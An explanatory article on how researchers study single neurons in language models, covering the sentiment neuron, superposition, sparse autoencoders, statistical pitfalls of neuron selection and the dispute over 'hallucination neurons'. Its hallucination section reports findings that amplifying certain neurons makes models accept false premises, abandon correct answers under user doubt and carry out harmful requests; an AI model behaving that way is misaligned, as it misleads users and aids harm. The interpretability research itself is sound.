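# Evidence from single neurons in language models and how to validate it

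## What a neuron is and what can be claimed about one

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Much of its computation takes place in small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, called its activation, from a list of input numbers and passes on a result that depends on the activation. A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and their functions are learned during training rather than assigned by people.

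Interpretability researchers often start with one neuron when they study how a language model produces its outputs. They look at the texts that make it most active, read its weights, change its value while the model runs, and then write a short description such as "responds to French text". These methods yield different kinds of evidence, and a neuron's role may look clear under one method but much less clear under another.

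### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early example dates from before transformers became the standard design for language models. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. The network was an LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. It processed the text one byte at a time, predicting the next byte and carrying its state forward.

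The three researchers ran each review through the network, recorded the values of all 4,096 units after the last byte, and trained a logistic regression classifier to predict from these values whether the review was favourable. A simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations is called a probe. One unit stood out for its contribution to the probe. On film reviews from the IMDB dataset, the distribution of its final values had two separate peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive ones. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for the probe on all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues inferred from this gap of 0.58 percentage points that the unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the network retained.

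They also had the network write reviews with the unit fixed at 1 or −1. It produced praise for hammocks and trousers at 1 and mostly complaints at −1, though some of the −1 samples still contained a sentence of praise.

The inference from the 0.58 points has a gap in it. One unit can hold nearly everything a probe needs while the other 4,095 units hold the same information over again. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked for this, using the weights that Radford and colleagues had released. On each of four review datasets they trained the probe on all units, on all units except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. The accuracies, in percent, were these:

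| Dataset | All units | Sentiment unit deleted | Sentiment unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews, single sentences) | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| MR (short film reviews) | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| CR (customer reviews) | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment unit lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points on three datasets and raised it slightly on SST. Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 100 units at random, trained a probe on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of the random sets outperformed the sentiment unit. The random units were control neurons, which are neurons that the hypothesis does not single out but that get the same treatment for comparison.

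The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since one probe has 100 inputs and the other has one. Needing about 100 other units to match this one could even be a sign of how unusual it is. Still, the deletion results show that a probe can find sentiment outside this unit. They don't show how far the language model relied on the unit when it wrote reviews, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the probe's inputs and left the model itself unchanged.

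### The neuron in a transformer

Today's language models are transformers, in which the word "neuron" has a narrower meaning. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave a description of transformers that much later work follows. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Each layer reads from this vector and adds the result of its computation back in. The running sum is called the residual stream. Attention layers, which move information from one token's stream to another's, alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which work on each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token.

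A neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP layer. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that many neuron studies use, the layer computes the following function, here in the notation of Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}x + b_{\mathrm{in}}) + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

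Here $x$ is the residual stream at one token after a rescaling step, the two matrices $W$ and the two bias vectors $b$ are numbers fixed in training, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Row $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ and column $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ belong to neuron $j$. Its activation on this token is

$$a_j = \sigma(w_{\mathrm{in}}^{j} \cdot x + b_{\mathrm{in}}^{j})$$

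and it adds $a_j\,w_{\mathrm{out}}^{j}$ to the residual stream. The output of the whole layer is the sum of these contributions plus $b_{\mathrm{out}}$. The input weights thus determine on which tokens a neuron is active, the output weights give the direction in which it pushes the stream, and the activation sets how hard it pushes.

Suppose a toy residual stream holds three numbers, $x = (1, 2, -1)$, and a neuron has input weights $(1, 1, -1)$ and bias $-1$. The weighted sum plus the bias is $1 + 2 + 1 - 1 = 3$. Let $\sigma$ be the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The activation is then 3. With output weights $(0, 0.5, -1)$, the neuron adds $(0, 1.5, -3)$ to the stream. If the unembedding scores the token "good" by the second number and "bad" by the third, the neuron raises the score of "good" by 1.5 and lowers that of "bad" by 3, ignoring the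 effects of later layers. On a different token, with $x = (-1, 0, 1)$, the sum including the bias is $-3$, so the activation is 0 and the neuron adds nothing. GPT-2 uses a smoother function, GELU, which would give activations of 2.996 and $-0.004$ in the two cases. Many newer models have gated neurons, whose activation is a product of two values and can be strongly negative as well as positive.

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with zero, an average or another fixed value, running the rest of the model as usual, and seeing what changes. In the toy example, ablating the neuron to zero removes its whole contribution, $(0, 1.5, -3)$. If its average activation over a dataset is 1, ablating it to the mean leaves a contribution of $(0, 0.5, -1)$.

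### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to more than one concept, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. In blinded tests on ordinary transformers, the same team found that a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis about what activates a neuron for about 35% of MLP neurons.

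The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of the text than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three properties. French text activates the first neuron, legal text activates the second, and recipes activate both equally. The first neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both French and recipes. A French contract also activates both neurons, so the layer can't distinguish it from a recipe, but this does little harm if French contracts are rare. A layer with thousands of neurons can use a very large number of such combinations that hardly interfere with one another.

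Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and cite work in which such neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each property to have its own. The blog post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes one way this can happen. The properties may lie along perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons, even though there are no more directions than neurons.

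On either account, a better unit of analysis might be a direction that cuts across many neurons, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to learn such directions. An SAE is a separate network. It takes a vector of activations $h$, re-expresses it as a much longer list $z$ of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

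$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over a large body of text. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises large and numerous feature values, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Many of the resulting features are easier to describe than neurons are, and from about 2023 much of the field moved over to them. Some researchers use transcoders instead, a related kind of network that learns to imitate an MLP layer from input to output.

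Researchers still use neurons, largely because they are the model's own units, so studying them takes no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. Neurons also give the computation preferred axes, because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such axes, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior.

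*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of neurons' poor reputation to how they were measured. Earlier comparisons with SAEs used the output of the MLP layer, where $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ has already mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, along with a better method for scoring each unit's influence, and found that they could account for a behaviour with about as few neurons as SAE features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for such groups of neurons on a larger scale.

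There is also evidence that the learned dictionaries partly duplicate neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the weights of transcoder features with those of single neurons in 13 publicly available transcoders. In late layers, close to half of the features active at any time were near copies of single neurons, and these copies reappeared more reliably than other features when training started from a different random seed. Transcoders were much better than neurons at fine distinctions. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text on which each was most active. The features were active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neurons almost never were. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their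 highest activations, but noticeably harder across the full range. Judging a neuron only by its strongest examples will therefore tend to make it seem easier to interpret than it is.

### Six claims about one neuron

"The sentiment neuron" is a name that can stand for several different claims. Let X be what a neuron responds to and Y an effect on what the model does. In rough order of strength, one might claim:

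1. The neuron activates on X in this sample of texts.
2. It responds to X and to little else.
3. It causes Y.
4. It alone is responsible for Y.
5. Other neurons in the model work the same way.
6. Other models have such a neuron.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next, but a later claim can sometimes hold even when an earlier one fails. For example, a neuron may appear in many models without being solely responsible for anything.

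The two humps on IMDB establish the first claim for the sentiment unit. Showing that it tracks "little else" requires testing it on texts that carry no sentiment, and on texts where sentiment is separated from the things that usually accompany it. Donnelly and Roegiest ran a test of the second kind by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence. The accuracy of the probe on all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. They did not run this test on the sentiment unit alone, but the result suggests that the unit may track recent words of praise or blame more than the reviewer's verdict. Radford and colleagues had described the unit as an estimate of local sentiment.

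The step from responding to causing is the one methodologists have worked out most fully. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Judea Pearl's distinction between associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened in one particular case). The paper's example is a chat model that refuses harmful requests. If some activations predict refusal, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from them. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that the intervention has that effect on the prompts tested. It does not show that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new attempts to trick the model.

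Measuring a unit's selectivity is a poor substitute for intervening on it. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared how strongly each unit in an image network favoured one class of image with how much ablating it hurt the network's performance. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Not all language-model results fit this pattern. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites a study in which ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. Radford and colleagues did intervene on their sentiment unit, and the reviews they generated are evidence that the unit influences tone. But they published samples without a success rate or a comparison in which they held other units at the same values.

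The sentiment unit is not the only source of sentiment information for a probe. Determining whether the language model itself relies only on this unit would require ablating the unit in the running network and checking whether the model's reviews lose their tone. Even then, a small average effect could be misleading. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a reply to Morcos and colleagues, reports that removing one unit from an image network can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy.

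The claim about other neurons has a selection problem. Radford and colleagues noticed this unit because it stood out from 4,095 others, so it is a bad guide to what the others do. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a probe on each unit separately and found some that rivalled the sentiment unit and many that were of little use for predicting sentiment.

The sentiment unit reappears in other models more than one might expect. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network and found a similar unit, as Nvidia had in its own reproduction. In both cases the sign was reversed, so high values went with negative reviews. Both networks were built to reproduce the original and had much the same design. Across GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point, Gurnee and colleagues found that just 1 to 5% of neurons had counterparts that were consistently active on the same inputs.

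## How researchers choose which neurons to study

The sentiment unit was one of 4,096. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 MLP layers with 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 in total. Nobody can study them all by hand, so researchers who study a single neuron first need a method for choosing it, and that method affects how strong the later evidence is.

### Browsing, ranking and sparse probing

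The simplest method is to browse. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text, lists the passages on which each neuron is most active, and reads the lists until one shows a clear pattern. This can turn up neurons that nobody would have thought to look for, but it favours neurons whose strongest examples look alike. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a 70-million-parameter model that responds to many unrelated phrases, among them "prime factors". On 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone browsing would probably have taken it for a detector of those words.

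A researcher who already has a property in mind can rank the neurons instead. This takes a set of texts with labels for the property, such as past or present tense, and a score for each neuron. One common score is the difference between the neuron's average activations under the two labels. Another comes from the weights of a linear probe, which predicts the label from all the activations together:

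$$P(y=1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1a_1 + \dots + w_na_n)}}$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and training sets the constant $b$ and the weights $w_j$. The researcher sorts the neurons by the absolute value of $w_j$. A large weight does not always mean an important neuron. If one neuron's activations are ten times smaller than another's, it needs ten times the weight to make the same contribution, so the researcher needs to rescale the activations first. A neuron can also get a small weight because a near copy of it has a large one.

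Sparse probing limits the probe to $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, the goal is to find the neuron that best predicts the property. The search quickly gets harder as $k$ grows, since a layer of 10,240 neurons contains about 179 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues therefore discarded most neurons, keeping those whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the property. They then trained a probe on the remaining neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, retrained, and repeated until $k$ were left. For small $k$, they also used an exact algorithm that can prove its choice is the best. They applied these methods to more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

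Gurnee and colleagues' best-known find is a neuron that is active on French text and little else. They found it by averaging each neuron's activations over passages from the proceedings of the European Parliament and training probes to recognise the language. Setting it to zero in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the model's prediction error (its loss) on French by 8% and left other languages almost unaffected. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, ablating one such neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. The neuron also responds to French names in text that isn't French, and they stress how hard it is to prove that a neuron has no other rare triggers.

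The neurons that a sparse probe selects depend heavily on the examples that lack the property being probed. A probe for politicians may select a neuron for politics in general if the other examples are all names of people, or a neuron for people if they are random words. In one case, a neuron identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in the labelled data. But over ordinary text, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. Tokens outside titles are so common that even a low false positive rate can produce more false positives than true positives.

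Sparse probes also tend to miss duplicates. As with the sentiment unit, a probe can succeed with one neuron even when others carry the same information.

### Why chosen neurons need new data

Suppose a researcher tests each of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons for a link to some property and counts every result with $p$ below 0.001 as a hit. The $p$-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none. Even if no neuron had anything to do with the property, the expected number of hits would be

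$$348{,}160 \times 0.001 \approx 348$$

This average holds even if the neurons are correlated, but correlation makes the false hits cluster, so their count varies more. A researcher who published the ten best neurons would be reporting ten false hits with very small $p$-values.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a neuron here must reach $p < 0.05/348{,}160$, or about 0.00000014, to keep the chance of any false hit below 5%. The other remedy is to test the chosen neurons again on new texts. Of 348 false hits, about 17 would pass a second test at $p < 0.05$, and probably none would pass at $p < 0.001$.

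New data also corrects the estimate of an effect's size. If 348,160 independent neurons carried no information about a label, the strongest would still typically have a correlation of about 0.45 with it on 100 labelled texts. On another 100 texts, that neuron's expected correlation would be zero. Estimates of real effects shrink as well, because the top-ranked neuron usually got there partly by luck.

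In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, an early transformer, with random weights. Although the network had learned nothing, some directions in its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with sentiment at $p < 0.05$, and a probe classified the reviews better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The correction helps less with a probe, because even a random network turns different words into different vectors, and the probe can learn which vectors go with praise. For probes, the useful comparison is between the trained network and a randomised copy.

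Retesting works only if the new data played no part in choosing the neurons. In *NeuroActiSep*, for example, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) looked for neurons that predict whether a model is about to answer a question falsely, using 8,000 answers to questions from one dataset, CounterFact. They then trained new classifiers using the same neurons on two other datasets, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. For tests within CounterFact, they repeated the selection separately on each training portion. Choosing the neurons from all the data before setting some aside for testing would have let the test examples influence the choice.

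### Good classifiers, poor rankings

Researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by giving the top neurons to the same probe that produced the ranking and reporting the accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed two problems with this method in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They worked mainly with a multilingual version of BERT, and their "neurons" were the 768 entries of the vector that each layer passes on, not the hidden units of an MLP layer. The problems apply to both kinds of neuron.

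The accuracy depends on both the quality of the ranking and the quality of the classifier. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by pairing two classifiers with rankings from different methods. A linear probe ranks neurons by weight. A Gaussian classifier models each neuron's values as a bell curve and adds the most helpful neuron at each step. A method they call Probeless uses only the differences between average values. They also tried each ranking in reverse and a random order, and ran the experiments on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

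In almost half of the combinations, every ranking did better than random order and random order did better than every reversed ranking, as expected. In the others, one classifier using neurons in random or even reversed order could beat the other classifier using its own top neurons. The Gaussian classifier often won because it memorised which words carried which label, so its wins are not evidence that it chose better neurons. A fair comparison of rankings has to use the same classifier throughout. When the linear probe was tested on both rankings, it was more accurate with a small set of neurons from the Gaussian ranking than with a small set from its own.

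The other problem is that a neuron may encode information that the model does not use. To test for this, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons and looked at the word the model then predicted. Setting neurons to zero had little effect, and in layer 2 they could zero about 400 of the 768 in most cases without raising the error rate. Shifting each neuron from its average under one label towards its average under another worked better, and might turn "makes" into "made". They counted how often a prediction kept its dictionary form but changed the target attribute. For Spanish number (singular or plural) in layer 12, Probeless reached 40% with 80 neurons, the linear ranking 23% with 150, and the Gaussian ranking 16% with 140. In the probing tests, the Gaussian ranking had been the best for small sets and Probeless had usually come last.

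The comparison was somewhat biased towards Probeless, because the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference. This may explain part of Probeless's lead. Still, a ranking that scores well when tested with a probe can clearly be a poor guide to which neurons will change the model's output.

### The hallucination neurons

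Research on "hallucination neurons" involves all of these problems. A hallucination is a fluent but false answer. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict when it will hallucinate, and that the same neurons make it comply with requests it ought to question. Within a year, several other groups had tested parts of this claim.

Gao and colleagues put general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA to six models, ten times each. For each model they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. GPT-4o marked the words in each response that contained the actual answer. On those words, and separately on the rest of the response, they measured the share of the layer's output that came from each neuron:

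$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = \frac{|a_j|\,\lVert w_{\mathrm{out}}^{j}\rVert_2}{\lVert h\rVert_2}$$

where $h$ is the output of the whole MLP layer. The absolute value means that activations of 3 and −3 count the same, even though they push the residual stream in opposite directions.

They then trained a probe on the contributions of all neurons, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty), which drives most weights to exactly zero. They classed the neurons left with positive weights, whose contributions point towards a hallucination, as hallucination neurons. There were roughly 35 in Gemma 3 4B and 9 in Llama 3.1 8B.

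Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This favoured neurons that can be suppressed without harming the model's answers, so a later finding that they are safe to suppress would partly result from how they were selected.

The probes correctly classified 70.1% to 83.6% of new responses to TriviaQA questions, depending on the model. Half of these responses were hallucinated. Probes on the same number of random neurons were right 56.1% to 68.4% of the time. The advantage carried over to web questions (NQ-Open) and biomedical ones (BioASQ). It mostly held for questions about things that don't exist, although the probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.1% on these, which is worse than guessing. Probes trained on the chat models also worked on the corresponding base models,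 so the signal seems to arise before fine-tuning.

To test causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon correct answers when the user expressed doubt, and carry out harmful requests, though the trend was uneven in places. They don't report running the same test on random neurons, so it is hard to tell whether tripling the activations of a few dozen other neurons would have had a similar effect.

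### Five checks on the hallucination neurons

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They used 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. They kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, so their sets may include neurons that are more active on correct answers. Each set had two to ten neurons.

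Hallucination detection replicated. For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance. Cavus and colleagues add that their results on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original ones, but they are comparing two different quantities, AUROC minus 0.5 in their study and the difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons in the original.

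They then ran five checks, each with a warning sign. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B:

| Check | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do selected neurons correlate with unselected ones? | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 in size | 19 of 22 (TriviaQA 7 of 10, BioASQ 8 of 8, NQ-Open 4 of 4) |
| Does resampling the data give the same neurons? | Mean Jaccard similarity below 0.7 | 0.47 (TriviaQA), 0.69 (BioASQ), 0.45 (NQ-Open) |
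| Do L1 and L2 penalties pick the same neurons? | Overlap below 50% | 10% (TriviaQA), 25% (BioASQ), 0% (NQ-Open) |
| Does suppressing them do more than suppressing random neurons from the same layers? | No fixed threshold | On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 2.4 points with selected neurons and 1.4 with random ones |
| Do different datasets give the same neurons? | Mean Jaccard similarity near zero | TriviaQA and BioASQ share 4, TriviaQA and NQ-Open share 1, BioASQ and NQ-Open share none |

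The count of 22 includes ten TriviaQA neurons from a repeat run. The main run, which produced the detection and suppression figures, selected nine.

Jaccard similarity measures how far two sets agree. It is the number of members they share divided by the number of different members they have between them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one run picks neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another picks 3, 4 and 5, they share two of the five distinct neurons, so $J = 0.4$. For two sets of ten neurons, a value of 0.47 means that they share six or seven. That is far more than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons, but about a third of the set still changes when the training data changes a little. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found almost the same figure, 0.467, when they retrained their probes with different random seeds. They took it as confirmation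 that the signal is real, whereas Cavus and colleagues treat such a value as a warning. Both can be right, because the signal may be real without belonging to those particular neurons.

The instability comes from how the L1 penalty handles similar neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on that activation. The L1 penalty is the same whether one neuron gets all the weight ($1 + 0 = 1$) or the two share it evenly ($0.5 + 0.5 = 1$). If the neurons differ very slightly, the one that happens to fit the training sample better can get all the weight while the other gets zero, and in another sample the other neuron may get it all. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so it is 1 for one neuron alone and $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ for an even split. L2 therefore spreads the weight over both. With 50 near copies, each gets about a fiftieth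 of the weight, and the neuron that L1 picked may fall far down the L2 ranking.

The three checks on correlation, resampling and L2 therefore measure much the same thing, so failing all three is weaker evidence than three independent failures would be. The correlation check also lacks a baseline. Each selected neuron had nearly 348,160 possible partners, and Cavus and colleagues don't report how many randomly chosen neurons also have a partner correlated above 0.7. If most do, the result describes the model's neurons in general more than the selection. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this baseline. A single L1 fit cannot show that the neurons it returns are the only ones carrying the signal, or even the best ones.

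### The weak null for shared neurons

Cavus and colleagues see the neurons that recur across datasets as a sign of a partly shared core. They calculate a probability of $2.4 \times 10^{-17}$ that TriviaQA and BioASQ would share four neurons by chance, and of 0.0001 that TriviaQA and NQ-Open would share one. Both figures assume that each selection draws uniformly from all 348,160 neurons. Almost any real selection procedure would produce more overlap than uniform drawing. Many neurons hardly vary from one answer to the next and could never be picked. Also, unless the researcher rescales the inputs, an L1 penalty favours neurons with large contributions, and those contributions may well be large on every dataset.

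If only 100 neurons had a realistic chance of selection, sets of ten and four drawn from them would share at least one neuron about 35% of the time, so the single neuron common to TriviaQA and NQ-Open could easily be due to chance. Sets of ten and eight would share four or more only about 0.3% of the time, so the overlap between TriviaQA and BioASQ is probably real, though far less surprising than the published figure suggests. Gemma on TriviaQA and MedGemma on BioASQ also share three neurons, which is less surprising than it would be for unrelated models because the two belong to the same family.

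### Whether the neurons control anything

Cavus and colleagues conclude that suppressing the selected neurons has an effect beyond that of random neurons. Their own numbers, which give the share of correct answers, don't bear this out:

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Selected neurons suppressed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
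| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

On MedGemma, suppressing the random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, from 0.486 to 0.504, while suppressing the selected neurons lowered it by 0.9 points. The significance test ($p = 0.026$) compares the suppressed model with the unchanged one. It shows that suppression had an effect, but doesn't compare selected neurons with random ones. On Gemma, the selected neurons had the larger effect, but only by one percentage point, or five questions in 500, and the random result has no measure of spread.

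Suppressing these neurons lowered accuracy in both models, although it should have raised accuracy if the neurons promoted hallucination. Doubling them also lowered accuracy. This looks more like a general disturbance than a specific effect on truthfulness. Some of the neurons may have had negative weights, which would help explain the drop under suppression. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether the model's other abilities suffered, and they say that general damage could account for the effect.

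Larger experiments also found that changing selected neurons had little effect. Vaddi and Vaddi tested three models on 200 questions from each of six subject areas. Setting the selected neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, which was not significant, and tripling their values had no greater effect. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on four models and four medical datasets. Interventions changed the output by an average of 0.012 for selected neurons and 0.008 for random neurons, and the confidence interval for the difference just included zero. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. Some of these tests included fewer than 50 hallucinations and could easily have missed a small effect, but those with more hallucinations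 found no significant effect either.

### How widely the signal is spread

If hallucinations leave traces in many neurons, a large enough random set should also detect them. Vankadaru and colleagues found that selected neurons did better than random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and random sets had caught up by about 300. In Llama 3.1 8B, 500 random neurons from the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe.

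Derogar Odolou and colleagues found similar results when they compared their selected neurons with 250 random sets drawn from the same layers in the same proportions. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons scored higher at every set size from 4 to 256, with the biggest lead in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, the lead was less consistent, and one of the three models showed none. With several thousand neurons, random sets scored slightly higher even on the data used for the selection, at 0.829 against 0.825 for the Mistral model. The neurons at the bottom of the ranking scored only about 0.51, so the selected neurons would have looked excellent if these had been the only control. They are a weak control because the ranking puts a neuron at the bottom when its average hardly differs between true and false answers.

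Gao and colleagues chose sets of roughly 10 to 240 neurons, mostly in the size range where selection helps. These sets outperformed random neurons, but that doesn't show that the information is confined to the chosen neurons.

It is also unclear how well neurons selected on one kind of question work on others. Vaddi and Vaddi trained probes on six subject areas in five models and tested each probe on the other areas. The average AUROC fell from 0.783 to 0.563, barely above chance. They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different fields. However, Cavus and colleagues found AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868 when they moved probes between their three datasets.

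The choice of tasks probably explains much of this difference. Cavus and colleagues used three datasets of factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi included tasks such as judging the sentiment of financial news, deciding whether an action is moral and spotting security flaws in code, and they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. When a task has only a few possible answers and most of the model's mistakes are the same wrong answer, a probe can do well by recognising which answer the model gave. That answer may usually be right on another task, which could explain why some probes did much worse than chance. For example, one trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions.

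The claim about compliance is still open. The later experiments measured whether answers were correct, whereas Gao and colleagues measured whether models gave in to false premises, pressure and harmful requests. Neurons could affect one without affecting the other. To test the claim, researchers would need to repeat Gao and colleagues' interventions with random neurons from the same layers, and preferably also with neurons that matter as much to the model's general abilities.

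## Reading the texts on which a neuron activates

After choosing a neuron, researchers usually read the texts on which its activation is most extreme, known as its top examples. To find these texts, they run the model over a corpus (a large body of text), record the neuron's activation on every token, and keep the $k$ texts with the most extreme values. A person or another language model then reads the top examples and looks for something they share.

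For *GLUScope*, a tool for browsing neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the open model OLMo-7B over 45,734 texts with about 20 million tokens. They kept 16 texts per list, with a separate list for each sign combination because OLMo's neurons are gated. Each text appears at most once in a list, so one repetitive document can't fill it. A list shows the neuron's peak on 16 of the 20 million tokens, less than one in a million.

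### What the list leaves out

A list of a neuron's top examples doesn't show what the neuron responds to at moderate activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, a 2024 paper on image networks, describes a neuron whose top examples are related to snow but which responds to dogs at lower activations.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar shifts in Llama 3.2 3B, using news articles sorted into four topics. One unit took its typical value for technology news on articles about microprocessors. Its value was near the upper edge of its range on articles about Wi-Fi subscription plans and orders for mobile phones, and near the lower edge on articles about marathon-running mice and soldiers voting by e-mail. These units are entries of the vector that a layer passes on, not MLP neurons, and three articles per position are only enough to illustrate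 the idea.

The list of top examples also leaves out texts that fit the pattern but do not activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron activates only on the dogs and the cat. "Pet" and "animal" describe these three pictures equally accurately. The bear, monkey and flamingo show that "animal" is too broad, but they aren't among the top examples.

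Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, looked for such misses among SAE features in Gemma 3 27B. Karne chose features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatically written labels described a meaning. The features failed to activate up to four times as often on Serbian translations of the same sentences as on English paraphrases. Choosing the features on English sentences favours English, so the fourfold gap is an upper bound. Serbian has two alphabets that correspond letter for letter, and the features missed up to 1.35 times as many sentences in Cyrillic as in Latin script. This comparison is less biased because the selection doesn't favour either alphabet.

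### The BERT illusion

Top examples also depend on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT puts a special token at the start of each input, and researchers often use its final vector to represent the whole sentence. The "neurons" in this study are the 768 entries of that vector, not MLP neurons.

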